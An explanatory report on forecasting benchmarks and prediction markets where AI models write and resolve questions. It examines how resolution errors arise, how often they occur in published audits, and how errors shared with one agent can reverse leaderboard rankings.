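# When AI models supply the answer key: errors in model-resolved questions and their effect on rankings of AI agents

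## What it means for a model to supply the ground truth

A benchmark for AI systems is a set of questions with an answer key. Developers run their systems on the questions, compare the answers with the key and publish the scores as a ranking, or leaderboard. People wrote most of the older keys, but in a number of recent benchmarks AI models write the questions, decide the correct answers, or do both. The scores are then used to rank models, sometimes including the ones that produced the key. Forecasting benchmarks rely on this most, because nobody knows the answers when the questions are published and someone has to find out what happened weeks or months later. Any key of this kind will contain some mistakes. Some lower every system's score without changing the ranking, while others put a worse system above a better one.

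### One question, from wording to leaderboard

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models at the company FutureSearch wrote 1,499 yes/no questions in the autumn of 2025 and settled them the following January. One question was whether the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the U.S. Treasury that runs economic sanctions, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its main sanctions list, under either of two executive orders, between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Competing models each gave a probability of YES, based on web research done in late October.

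On 3 December OFAC listed seven Venezuelan nationals and four businesses with ties to the criminal organisation Tren de Aragua. OFAC's notice (2025) cites one of the two orders, number 13224, for all eleven. The true outcome, meaning what a careful, fully informed person applying the question's rules would record, was therefore almost certainly YES.

The three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that looked for the answer in January got it wrong. Bosse and colleagues attribute the error to the model concluding that an event didn't happen because a search found no report of it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the listings in a press release, *Treasury Targets Money Laundering Network Supporting Venezuelan Terrorist Organization Tren de Aragua*, but a resolver had to find that page or the notice, check which order applied, and count the listings.

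A label is the answer that a benchmark records for a question. A resolution error is a label that differs from the true outcome, or any label on a question that the organisers should have annulled (removed from scoring) because nobody can fairly settle it. FutureSearch used a further model only when the three copies disagreed, so a unanimous NO would have entered the answer key without further checks.

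To see what that does to a score, suppose agent A had put the chance of YES at 70% and agent B at 10% (both numbers are invented). Forecasting benchmarks commonly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, coded 1 for YES and 0 for NO:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and an agent that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Scored against the true outcome, A gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and B gets (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Scored against the label NO, A gets 0.49 and B gets 0.01, so A receives the worse score even though it made the better forecast.

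One wrong label among 1,500 questions hardly matters. It changes the gap between A and B by twice the difference between their forecasts, which is 1.2 here, or 0.0008 when averaged over the whole set. In the FutureSearch ranking, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 second with 0.149. Closing that gap would take about nineteen wrong labels like this one, all at the expense of the same agent.

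The Brier score is "strictly proper": a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its real belief. An agent that believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%, where lower is better. But this guarantee applies to the $y$ that the benchmark records. If the resolver makes predictable mistakes, the agent that predicts the label gets the best expected score, even though the label differs from the actual outcome whenever the key is wrong.

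### Question writer, resolver, agent

The question writer composes the question and its rules. The resolver, which may be one model or several, decides the label. The agent is the system ranked on the leaderboard, usually a model with tools such as web search. People or data feeds can also write and resolve questions, as they did in older forecasting tournaments.

One model often fills more than one role, mostly for practical reasons. Writing questions, resolving them and forecasting all require a model that can search the web and reason about what it finds. A team that has built a good research agent will want to use it for all three tasks, with the strongest model available, which is also the model whose rank people most want to know. In the FutureSearch study, Gemini 3 Pro supplied all three regular resolvers and also ranked first, so the top-ranked model had helped produce the answer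 key. This alone doesn't prove that the overlap helped it, since it was the newest model in the comparison and could be expected to do well.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), AI agents wrote 254 of the 287 questions, and a separate agent from the same model family reviewed them for ambiguity. The outcomes of those 254 came from official sources, each with a link and a quotation. But one competitor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also screened the web pages that all the agents could read. It did so without seeing the questions, and it finished second in the main setting.

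Even when the resolver is not on the leaderboard itself, another model from the same developer may be. The two probably share much of their training data and methods, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Finding out, knowing and grading

People say that a model "provides the ground truth" in three different situations, and an error rate from one does not apply to the others.

In forecasting, the resolver has to find out what happened, and how hard that is depends on where the evidence is. Wang and colleagues give the easy example of whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics was due to publish the figure and did so on 13 August, so a resolver needs only one number from one known publisher. The sanctions question was harder because the resolver had to search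 a government list and count the results, with no sign if the search had missed something.

A fixed question differs from a forecasting question because all the information needed to answer it exists from the start. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) re-examines a set of medical calculations whose answer key came partly from GPT-4. In one case GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a physiologically impossible value. In another, faulty code counted one component of a coma score twice. A third question called for a high blood sugar correction in a patient whose blood sugar was low, so the right label was "not available", much like annulling a forecasting question. A doctor can recheck such a label at any time, whereas the web pages that would settle a forecasting question may change or vanish.

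A model acts as a judge when it decides whether an agent's free-form answer means the same thing as a reference answer that somebody has already supplied. Some benchmarks need several of these jobs done. *Curating the Future* presents about 52,000 open-ended forecasting questions that one model wrote from 250,000 news articles and another filtered. For such questions, someone has to establish what happened and then decide whether, for example, a party's initials and its full name are the same answer.

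Studies of forecasting benchmarks and prediction markets apply directly to cases where a model has to find out the answer. Audits of exams and clinical test sets, along with most research on crowdsourced labels, deal with fixed questions. Audits of automated graders deal with judging, as does search-engine evaluation, where a model decides whether a document is relevant to a query. The mathematics of noisy labels applies to all three, as long as its assumptions about where errors occur are correct.

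### Why anyone would automate this

The case for automation starts with the number of questions needed to tell forecasters apart. A forecast is a probability, but the event either happens or doesn't, so the better forecaster can score worse on a single question. Suppose events have a real chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.01, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. About 340 independent questions must resolve before the expected advantage is twice its standard error.

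Real tournaments can have too few questions to separate the top forecasters reliably. In the spring of 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared bots on 297 scored questions. Among the bots that differed only in the model and its settings, the leader averaged 11.3 points (higher is better), with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 15.5, and the runner-up averaged 8.9, with an interval from 6.4 to 11.5. On the 99 questions that professional forecasters also answered, the professionals beat the best bots by 1.25 points, but zero was well inside the interval. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

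Careful people are slower than models. An expert hired by FutureSearch, working with AI assistance, took 13 minutes per question on average and up to 55 minutes on the hardest. At the average pace, 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that one automated resolver costs roughly half a cent per question and is approximately 90% accurate. Speed also matters to developers. Metaculus' *MiniBench* runs fully automated tournaments of about two weeks to give bot builders quick feedback, "at the cost of some question quality".

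Benchmark designers can avoid model resolvers by using questions whose outcomes someone else already records. ForecastBench, as Epoch AI describes it, takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases of economic, financial and conflict data. This limits the variety of questions to what those sources cover.

There is also a theoretical argument for accepting some label errors. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, when comparing two yes/no classifiers with a large fixed labelling budget, it is usually better to buy one imperfect label for each of many items than several labels for each of fewer items. The result requires labels that are right more often than not, and it can fail when the items themselves are expensive. It can also fail when label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, which is the most important exception for model-resolved benchmarks.

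### Where the wrong labels fall

An independent error is a wrong label unrelated to how the agents answered, such as a typing slip. Class-conditional errors occur at different rates depending on whether the true answer is YES or NO. For example, a resolver that treats an empty search as NO will miss real events more often than it reports false ones. Correlated errors tend to fall on questions that particular agents also get wrong, or on questions they get right. If the resolver and agent B both overlook the same obscure government notice, B's wrong answer is marked correct.

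The table has ten questions and two agents, with two wrong labels in each faulty key.

| Question | True outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Key with scattered errors | Key that shares B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YES | YES | NO | YES | NO (wrong) |
| 2 | YES | YES | NO | YES | NO (wrong) |
| 3 | YES | YES | YES | NO (wrong) | YES |
| 4 | NO | NO | YES | NO | NO |
| 5 | NO | YES | NO | NO | NO |
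| 6 | NO | YES | YES | NO | NO |
| 7 | NO | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| 8 | NO | NO | NO | YES (wrong) | NO |
| 9 | NO | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| 10 | NO | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| A's correct answers | 8 | | | 6 | 6 |
| B's correct answers | 6 | | | 4 | 8 |

With scattered errors, both agents lose two points and A stays ahead. When the key contains the same errors as B, A loses two points on the questions where it correctly predicted the event, B gains two, and B moves ahead. If YES in the table stands for a 90% forecast and NO for 10%, the Brier scores follow the same pattern: 0.17 for A and 0.33 for B with correct labels, 0.33 and 0.49 with scattered errors, and 0.33 and 0.17 with shared errors. A's score is the same under both faulty keys, so nobody could tell from it which kind of error had occurred.

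Chance can produce the same reversal. Two wrong labels can fall on ten questions in 45 ways, of which three reverse the order, 18 produce a tie and 24 leave A ahead. Chance matters less on longer tests, because independent errors shrink the expected gap but don't reverse it as long as most labels are right. Correlated errors don't average out. If they outweigh A's real advantage, adding questions only makes the wrong order look more certain. Class-conditional errors can have a similar effect when agents differ in how often they answer YES. If a resolver changed all three YES outcomes in the table to NO, B, which answers YES less often, would lead by seven to five.

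Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. FutureSearch ranked five models, which makes ten pairs. If correcting the labels swapped only GPT-5 (0.149) and GPT-5 Mini (0.155), nine pairs would agree and one would not, so tau would be (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Swapping only first and second place would also give 0.8, although leaderboard readers would care much more about that change. Each of these swaps is a ranking reversal, meaning that two agents are in the opposite order from the one correct labels would give.

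### Answer keys without model resolvers

Answers supplied by people also contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten popular test sets. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to check 168 benchmarks and found critical faults in more than a quarter of the tasks. These faults included ambiguous tasks and broken software as well as wrong answers. The research group Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

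Forecasting platforms that rely on people to resolve questions also have problems. According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports about $972 million of trading volume in disputed markets on Polymarket, a prediction market where holders of a digital token vote on contested outcomes.

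## How a model writes and resolves a question, and where errors enter

Platforms such as Metaculus pay people to write and resolve questions. FutureSearch gave nearly all of that work to AI agents (here, models that alternate between reasoning and searching the web). Bosse and colleagues published the question counts and each agent's instructions, so readers can trace a question from a news article to its label and see where errors enter.

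### From 2,500 seeds to 1,499 questions

The process starts with a seed, a piece of text that suggests a subject. FutureSearch used 2,500 seeds: 1,800 news articles found through GDELT, a project that catalogues world events; 200 articles from Media Cloud, a similar service; and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, models tended to repeat themselves or propose topics too broad to settle. The seeds also determine which subjects the benchmark covers. Most came from about two weeks of news in September 2025, and the finished set has 121 questions on Gaza diplomacy and 61 on Iran's nuclear programme, but few on science.

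An agent read each seed, searched the web and proposed up to seven "proto-questions", which have a clear general point but are too vague to resolve. This produced 14,073 proto-questions, an average of between five and six per seed. In early trials without web search, models wrote outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its operators had already postponed it to 2026. They also made up sources for the answers.

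Another agent turned each proto-question into a full one with a title, background and rules. FutureSearch told it to define every term, give dates with a time zone, and make sure a source would resolve the question by 31 December. It also suggested replacing vague concepts with measurable ones. For example, the agent could ask whether one country will fire more than ten missiles at another within 24 hours, instead of whether the two will go to war. The missile question is easier to resolve but can miss events people care about, such as a naval blockade. A label that follows the missile rule is still correct in the sense used here, because the true outcome depends on the question's own rules.

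The instructions also told this agent to put numerical thresholds where the outcome was most uncertain. Such thresholds make a question useful for comparing forecasters, but they leave the resolver little room for error. One question asked whether coal would supply at least 16.00% of US electricity generation in October 2025, according to a particular government report. If the true figure is close to 16%, a resolver that reads the wrong column or month can easily give the wrong answer. With a threshold of 30%, the same mistake would probably not change the answer.

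Separate agents then checked each question. Two rated its quality and its clarity from "bad" to "great", and FutureSearch kept only questions rated "great" on both. A third judged whether an AI agent would be able to resolve the question, and FutureSearch kept only those rated "very certainly yes", which the instructions define as a better than 95% chance of success. A fourth made a quick forecast so that the team could drop questions with near-certain answers, but there were so few of these that the team kept them.

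These verifiers work before the event, so they can confirm that a web page shows a figure today, but not that the agency will still publish it in three months. They also make ordinary mistakes. FutureSearch hired outside forecasters to rate 149 of the generated questions. The forecasters rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 25 as trivial or uninteresting.

Finally, software grouped questions with similar meanings, and the model Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for duplicates within each group. After all the filters, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. Some of these still depended on the same event. One was whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would fly a second orbital mission, and another was whether it would launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission during the same eleven weeks. A resolver that overlooked one launch could get both questions wrong, so resolution errors may come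 in clusters.

### Looking up the answers

The three Gemini 3 Pro agents looked up the outcomes between 15 and 22 January 2026. One had a different prompt from the other two. Claude Opus 4.5 was the tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

FutureSearch told the resolvers to read the rules extremely literally, to try hard to find the named source, and not to stop at a search snippet. Each had to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, list the exact text of every search, and then identify where the argument might be wrong. These records make errors easier for a person to trace, but for most questions nobody read the arguments before the labels went into the key.

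Of the questions, 436 resolved YES, 1,058 resolved NO and five were annulled. A resolver that answered NO to everything would have agreed with about 71% of the key. This makes careless resolution hard to notice, because an agent that stops early and records NO will usually be right.

### Where resolution goes wrong

Sometimes the figure needed to resolve a question never appears. A human expert checked 100 of the labels and found three such questions. In one, the US government shutdown had halted the data collection, which the question writer could hardly have known. In the other two, the rules allowed only sources that don't publish the required data. The question writer introduced that mistake despite an explicit warning in its instructions, and the verifier assigned to check the source missed it.

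A resolver can still annul such a question, but the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none of the 1,499. All five annulments came from Opus, which saw only the disputed questions. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini accepting search snippets without checking whether the rules allow the source. The instructions may also have contributed. In the published prompt, which the team used with slight modifications, the resolution must be either true or false, and annulment is mentioned only in the later fields, where the resolver has to defend its answer and point out weaknesses. Opus annulled questions anyway, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation, but offering annulment as a third answer would be easy to try.

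In other cases the information exists but the agent can't reach it. Nearly all the agents the FutureSearch team had used by January 2026 struggled to fill in forms and search boxes, click to load more content, and extract specific values from long PDF files. The team names one exception, OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser. The sanctions list behind the Venezuela question is a database that poses this kind of difficulty. Agents often get around the problem by using news reports or other sites, where most figures also appear. The label then depends on somebody else's summary, which the agents occasionally misread.

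It is also hard to show that something did not happen. News outlets would have reported a US attack on Greenland, so a search that finds no reports is good evidence for NO. An empty search is weak evidence on whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable by the end of the year, because a tender notice could appear on a procurement site and get no press coverage. To interpret an empty search, the resolver has to estimate how much coverage the event would have received, and the search results don't provide that estimate.

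*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* gives similar examples from the prediction market Kalshi. Three models each read the same pages, at most ten per question, found with a single search. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The pages listed several hosts but not Powell, and all three models answered NO, although he did host. Another question was whether the S&P 500 would go above 6,699.99 in a period that ended on 1 January 2026. The search found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models again wrongly answered NO. In a third case, the pages implied that a bill would cut about $825 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, more than the $800 billion in the question. The models still answered NO because no page explicitly stated that the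 bill had become law.

These models were weaker than Gemini 3 Pro and could not search again, so their overall error rate is a poor guide to the FutureSearch system's. But the same mistake of answering NO when evidence is missing applies to that system too. Not all errors are wrong NOs, since the FutureSearch expert found two wrong yes/no labels, one a YES and the other a NO.

The Kalshi examples also include a plain misreading of the rules. One question was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, meaning the word in the lyrics, but one of the models took it to mean a performer called Star. Refining the wording carefully should prevent some mistakes like this.

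A model can also go wrong when a question depends on what a web page showed in the past. One FutureSearch question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any grants for the 2025 fiscal year on the awards pages of its Safe Streets and Roads for All programme between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini 3 Pro answered after seeing a "last updated" date from that period on the current site, but such a date shows only that something on the page changed then. Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

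Other questions in the set have the same risk. One was whether an Atlético Madrid player would be among the top three scorers on the Spanish league's statistics page at one second before midnight on 31 December. By mid-January that page could show goals from later matches, so a resolver would need an archived copy or a list of scorers as of the end of the year.

### How other benchmarks limit the resolver's job

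Most other forecasting benchmarks avoid some of these failures by restricting what they ask. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relied on organisations that already keep records. Its initial question bank held 2,060 questions from four prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and another 4,375 generated from fixed templates applied to five data sources, such as whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%. GPT-4o-mini sorted the questions by topic and removed poor ones, but it did not decide the answers. Any mistake by a market or a data provider still ends up in the answer key. While a market question remains open, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day, so an agent does well by agreeing with the crowd during that period.

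*FutureX* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and three universities, instead chose the web pages first and wrote questions around them. An agent collected 2,008 sites, models cut the list to 636, and people reduced it to 195. For sites without ready-made questions, a model drafted templates, and a person checked that software could retrieve the answers. The question in one template is which car will hold a given rank on a given list at the Chinese review site Dongchedi.

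When the answer is due, software downloads the page at four set times during the day, and ByteDance's model Seed1.5-Thinking extracts the result. The model is also given the question and the date, because a page may show results for several days. The typical failures are more mundane than in the FutureSearch system. A site blocks the download, or the model extracts the wrong entry or none. The team's reported success rate of above 97% is the share of questions for which it obtained an answer, whether or not the answer was right. FutureX was still running weekly rounds in September 2026, with results about two weeks after each submission, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026).

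*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate code for each source, rather than a model, to look up outcomes. The system is mainly for training forecasting models on the outcomes of their own predictions, and it applies templates to 72 websites to produce questions such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will be 84–85°F. It drops a question if the site hasn't published a result or the code can't match the result to the question.

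Over five days, about 36% of questions had no retrievable outcome on the evening after the forecast. FutureSearch annulled only 0.3%, but its resolvers started two weeks after the last deadline. Dropping a question is safer than guessing its answer, but the dropped questions are unlikely to be a random sample. Questions about postponed or cancelled events will drop out more often than questions about events that go to plan, and so will questions that rely on slow publishers.

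Wang and colleagues released their benchmark, FABench, after the outcomes were known, although its questions are posed as of 1 July 2026. They could therefore leave out any question whose source had failed to provide a result. Of 292 candidates written by agents, they kept 254, discarded 31 and left seven unresolved. They took the labels for the 254 from the first official release and had numerical results read twice. Agencies revise their statistics, and ForecastBench uses the latest available value, so the two benchmarks could record opposite labels for the same question about economic growth. The agents wrote some of FABench's questions with the outcomes visible, and this may have affected which ones they chose.

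A question can also be written from an article that already reports the outcome, so nobody has to search for what happened. *FutureSim* (2026) uses short-answer questions drawn from news articles, and the model DeepSeek v3.2 decides whether an agent's answer matches the recorded one. However, Wang and colleagues point out that question sets built this way consist of events chosen after the fact.

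The table compares how much of the labelling each design leaves to a model with what it gives up in return.

| Benchmark | Left to a model's judgement in labelling | Questions given up |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, Bosse and colleagues | Finding the evidence, applying the rules, deciding whether to annul | Those that a verifier doubts an agent could settle |
| ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues | Nothing | Anything without a market or a maintained data series |
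| *FutureX* | Extracting an answer from a known page | Anything outside 195 sites, and most yes/no market questions |
| FutureWorld, Han and colleagues | Nothing, since code does the lookup | Anything outside 72 sites or not published in time |
| FABench, Wang and colleagues | Reading a named official release | Events without a clear official record or a wide following |
| *FutureSim* | Taking the answer from an article and matching forecasts to it | Events that no article reported, including most non-events |

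The restrictions also change the mix of answers. About 29% of the FutureSearch questions resolved YES, compared with 62% in FABench. A resolver that records NO whenever it finds nothing could therefore miss about twice as many real events in a set like FABench. But scheduled official releases are much harder to miss than obscure tenders.

### Keeping only what an agent can resolve

FutureSearch also restricted its questions, but by how hard they would be to resolve instead of by source. The resolvability verifier had to try to open the source, report its current value, and consider whether a person could settle the question within ten minutes. Failure to open the source counted against the question, because a later agent with the same tools would probably fail too. This should improve the labels, but it also removes questions whose answers are behind a paywall or a search form, even if they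 would be good for testing forecasters.

The filter is far from perfect. Every surviving question was rated "very certainly yes", including the one about Venezuelan sanctions that the Gemini agents later got wrong. The verifier seems to have judged whether the source existed, but the difficulty was in searching it properly.

FutureSearch's own check found an error rate of roughly 5% on questions that an agent had already judged easy to resolve. The rate may be much higher for a company or ministry that uses the same resolvers on questions of its own choosing. FutureSearch resolved only the 1,499 questions that passed this screening, so there is no comparable figure for the other 12,574.

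The filter could also affect the ranking, even if every label were correct. The agents on the leaderboard rely on web research much like the verifier's. If the surviving questions are mostly ones where a web search quickly finds the relevant source, an agent that is unusually good at searching databases has fewer chances to show it. The size of this effect is unclear. To measure it, people would need to resolve a sample of the rejected questions and score the agents on those as well.

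Which questions pass also depends on which model checks them. A more capable verifier would let through questions whose answers are harder to look up, so two editions of the benchmark built a year apart could differ in difficulty even with the same instructions and similar news.

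## How often automated resolution is wrong

The estimate that about 5% of FutureSearch's labels are wrong comes from a single audit. Bosse and colleagues picked 100 of the 1,499 questions uniformly at random and hired an expert forecaster to resolve them carefully. The forecaster had AI assistance and spent an average of 13 minutes on each question.

The expert disagreed with the automated label on four questions. One was wrongly labeled YES, one was wrongly labeled NO, and two were labeled YES or NO when they should have been annulled. The resolvers annulled only one of the three questions that needed it.

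### How 4 in 100 becomes 4.9%

Four errors in 100 is 4%, but the published estimate is 4.9%. The difference comes from the uniform prior that Bosse and colleagues used. Before looking at any labels, they treat every error rate ε between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. After four errors and 96 correct labels, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{4}(1-\varepsilon)^{96}$$

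and the average of this distribution is

$$\frac{4+1}{100+2}=\frac{5}{102}\approx 4.9\%$$

A uniform prior therefore has the same effect as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct label to the audit. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds half of each and would give 4.5%.

The middle 95% of the error-rate distribution runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or between 24 and 147 wrong labels in a set of 1,499 questions. Even the lower figure is more than the 19 errors that would close the gap between the top two models if all 19 favoured the same model, though real errors may not.

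The estimate also depends on whether missed annulments count as errors, since they made up two of the four errors. Excluding the three questions that the expert would have annulled, two of 97 labels were wrong, or 2.1%. An operator could therefore describe the same resolvers as either 96% or 98% accurate.

The expert can make mistakes too. If the AI assistant overlooked the same government notice as the resolvers, the expert may have confirmed a wrong label, and the true error rate would be higher than the audit's estimate. If the expert marked a correct label as wrong, the estimate would be too high. A second person could resolve the same 100 questions independently to give some idea of how large these effects are.

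### Annulments and flawed questions

Applying the same method to the three questions that needed annulling gives an estimated rate of 3.9%, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Bosse and colleagues compare this favourably with Metaculus's historical rate of about 8%. If 8% of the FutureSearch questions needed annulling, a random sample of 100 would contain three or fewer only about 4% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 8%.

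Metaculus's 8% is the share of questions it annulled, whereas 3.9% is an estimate of the share a careful person would annul. FutureSearch's resolvers actually annulled 0.3%.

The sample also probably overstates how well the resolvers spot questions that need annulling. They annulled only five questions in the whole set, and one happened to be in the sample. Of the other 99 sampled questions, all labeled YES or NO, two needed annulling. At that rate, about 30 of the 1,494 questions labeled YES or NO would need annulling too. The resolvers would then have caught about one in seven of the questions that needed it, compared with one in three in the sample.

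Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2%, dismissed 16.8% as uninteresting and rejected 8.1% as flawed. (The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but 75.2% of 149 is 112.) The 8.1% is about twice the estimated annulment rate. Both figures may be right, because a question with ambiguous wording can still be resolved if the outcome clearly fits one answer.

FutureSearch itself later cut the set from 1,499 questions to 1,417 when reusing it in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). It removed questions with ambiguous rules, a risk of incorrect resolution, mismatched timing, or an outcome that someone could have known in advance.

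Most of the 82 removed questions, 5.5% of the total, were probably easy questions with correct labels. Removing them raised Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.138, which implies an average of only about 0.06 on them, and a good forecaster normally scores badly on a mislabelled question. The other possibility is that Gemini's forecasts and its labels were wrong in the same way.

Operators of newer forecasting sets describe their precautions but don't publish a comparable audit. FutureSearch (2026) used BTF-3, a set of 2,386 questions, to rank models between June and August. On the leaderboard, the company explains at length how it checked Claude Opus 5 for prior knowledge of the outcomes, but it gives no error rate for the labels.

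Numerical results in FABench are read twice, which should catch a misread digit but may not catch a figure taken from the wrong table. Wang and colleagues also matched 21 of their agent-written questions to Polymarket contracts on the same events. These contracts provide only a limited check on the labels, because 19 of them used a different source or a different rule for postponed events, so the market and the benchmark could disagree without either being wrong.

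### Tests on prediction markets

Prediction markets offer far more settled questions than any benchmark operator could pay an expert to check. In 2025 the company behind Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains, tested a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to resolve questions. The test covered 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading each.

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that a system using GPT-4o matched the recorded outcome on 89.3% of questions. The rate was 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics. The system rewrote each question to make its dates explicit and gathered full web pages through a search service, and GPT-4o reasoned from those pages to an answer.

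Most sports results can be looked up in an official source. The system had more trouble with questions that depended on counting events or putting them in order, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. News articles rarely report such counts because few readers want them, so a resolver has to find and count the individual tweets.

A resolver's overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of topics. Suppose a resolver gets 99.7% of sports questions right and 85% of everything else. It would score about 94% on a set that is 60% sports and 85% on a set with no sports. Sports made up only a small part of the FutureSearch questions, so Chainlink's sports result is of little use in estimating accuracy on them.

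UMA, the system that Polymarket uses to settle its markets, tested an AI resolver called the "Optimistic Truth Bot" on live markets. Normally a person proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it. By June 2025 the bot had processed more than 3,000 markets alongside the human proposers, without affecting any payouts. According to UMA (2025), it was right about 78% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on markets that ended in a plain YES or NO.

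The gap comes mainly from markets where the correct response was that it was too early to say. UMA says it designed the bot to hold back unless it could fully defend an answer. A benchmark resolver that starts work two weeks after the last deadline will encounter questions that are too early to answer much less often, so the 95% figure is more relevant to benchmarks. That figure also leaves out markets that ended in a 50:50 split, which are perhaps Polymarket's closest equivalent to annulled questions.

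The bot did best on sports and asset prices, getting 99.3% correct, because it could write code to fetch the result from a data provider. On markets about whether or how often somebody would say a particular word, it got 72% correct, not counting those where it was too early to answer. For these, it had to find the right livestream, get a usable transcript and count the words.

### Disputed markets and contested answers

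*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* covers only markets where someone challenged the proposed outcome. Polymarket's records, downloaded in October 2025, contained 140,582 markets. Of these, 558 had been disputed, and 259 of those had reached a final resolution. The researchers asked five models with web search to resolve the 259 markets. Each model answered three times per market, and the researchers used its majority answer.

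| Model | Agreement with the final outcome | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

A model giving the same answer repeatedly is not strong evidence that the answer is right. Qwen Max disagreed with the final outcome on 28 markets, but its three answers differed on only ten, so on at least 18 markets it gave the same answer three times and that answer did not match the outcome. If a benchmark's resolver used three copies of one model, they could do the same, and nothing would flag the question for review.

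The models were instructed to use only information from before the final decision, but a live search can still return articles about how the dispute ended. Some of the agreement may therefore come from models finding the outcome in those articles instead of working it out, which would make the figures too high.

It is also unclear how many of the disagreements were mistakes by the models. One of the best-known disputes was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The market drew more than $200 million in trading. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders considered a suit. Others objected that he wore no tie and the pieces didn't match. UMA's token holders decided on NO, and many traders protested.

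A model that answered YES in such a case would be marked wrong, although a careful person might well have agreed with it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote*, citing WIRED, reports that Polymarket itself described one contested decision as wrong, though UMA maintains that its voters "always converge on the truth" when a prediction market goes to a vote. If the vote were wrong on 5% of disputed markets, a perfect resolver would agree with it on only 95% of them.

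### Why the rates can't go on one scale

The table sets the main results side by side with the conditions that produced them.

| Questions | Resolver | Reference answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random FutureSearch questions, screened in advance for ease of resolution | Three Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 for disagreements | One expert | 96% |
| 1,660 outcomes from high-volume Polymarket markets | GPT-4o with gathered web pages | Polymarket's recorded outcome | 89.3% |
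| More than 3,000 live Polymarket markets | UMA's bot, using web search and data feeds | Final outcome on Polymarket | 78%, or 95% for plain YES/NO outcomes |
| 259 disputed Polymarket markets | Five single models with web search | Final outcome after a dispute | 71% to 90% |

Question difficulty probably explains much of the spread. GPT-4o scored 89.3% in Chainlink's system on heavily traded markets and 78.4% on disputed ones. The search tools and prompts also differed, so the disputes may not explain the whole eleven-point gap. This is still the closest available comparison of ordinary and disputed questions with the same underlying model.

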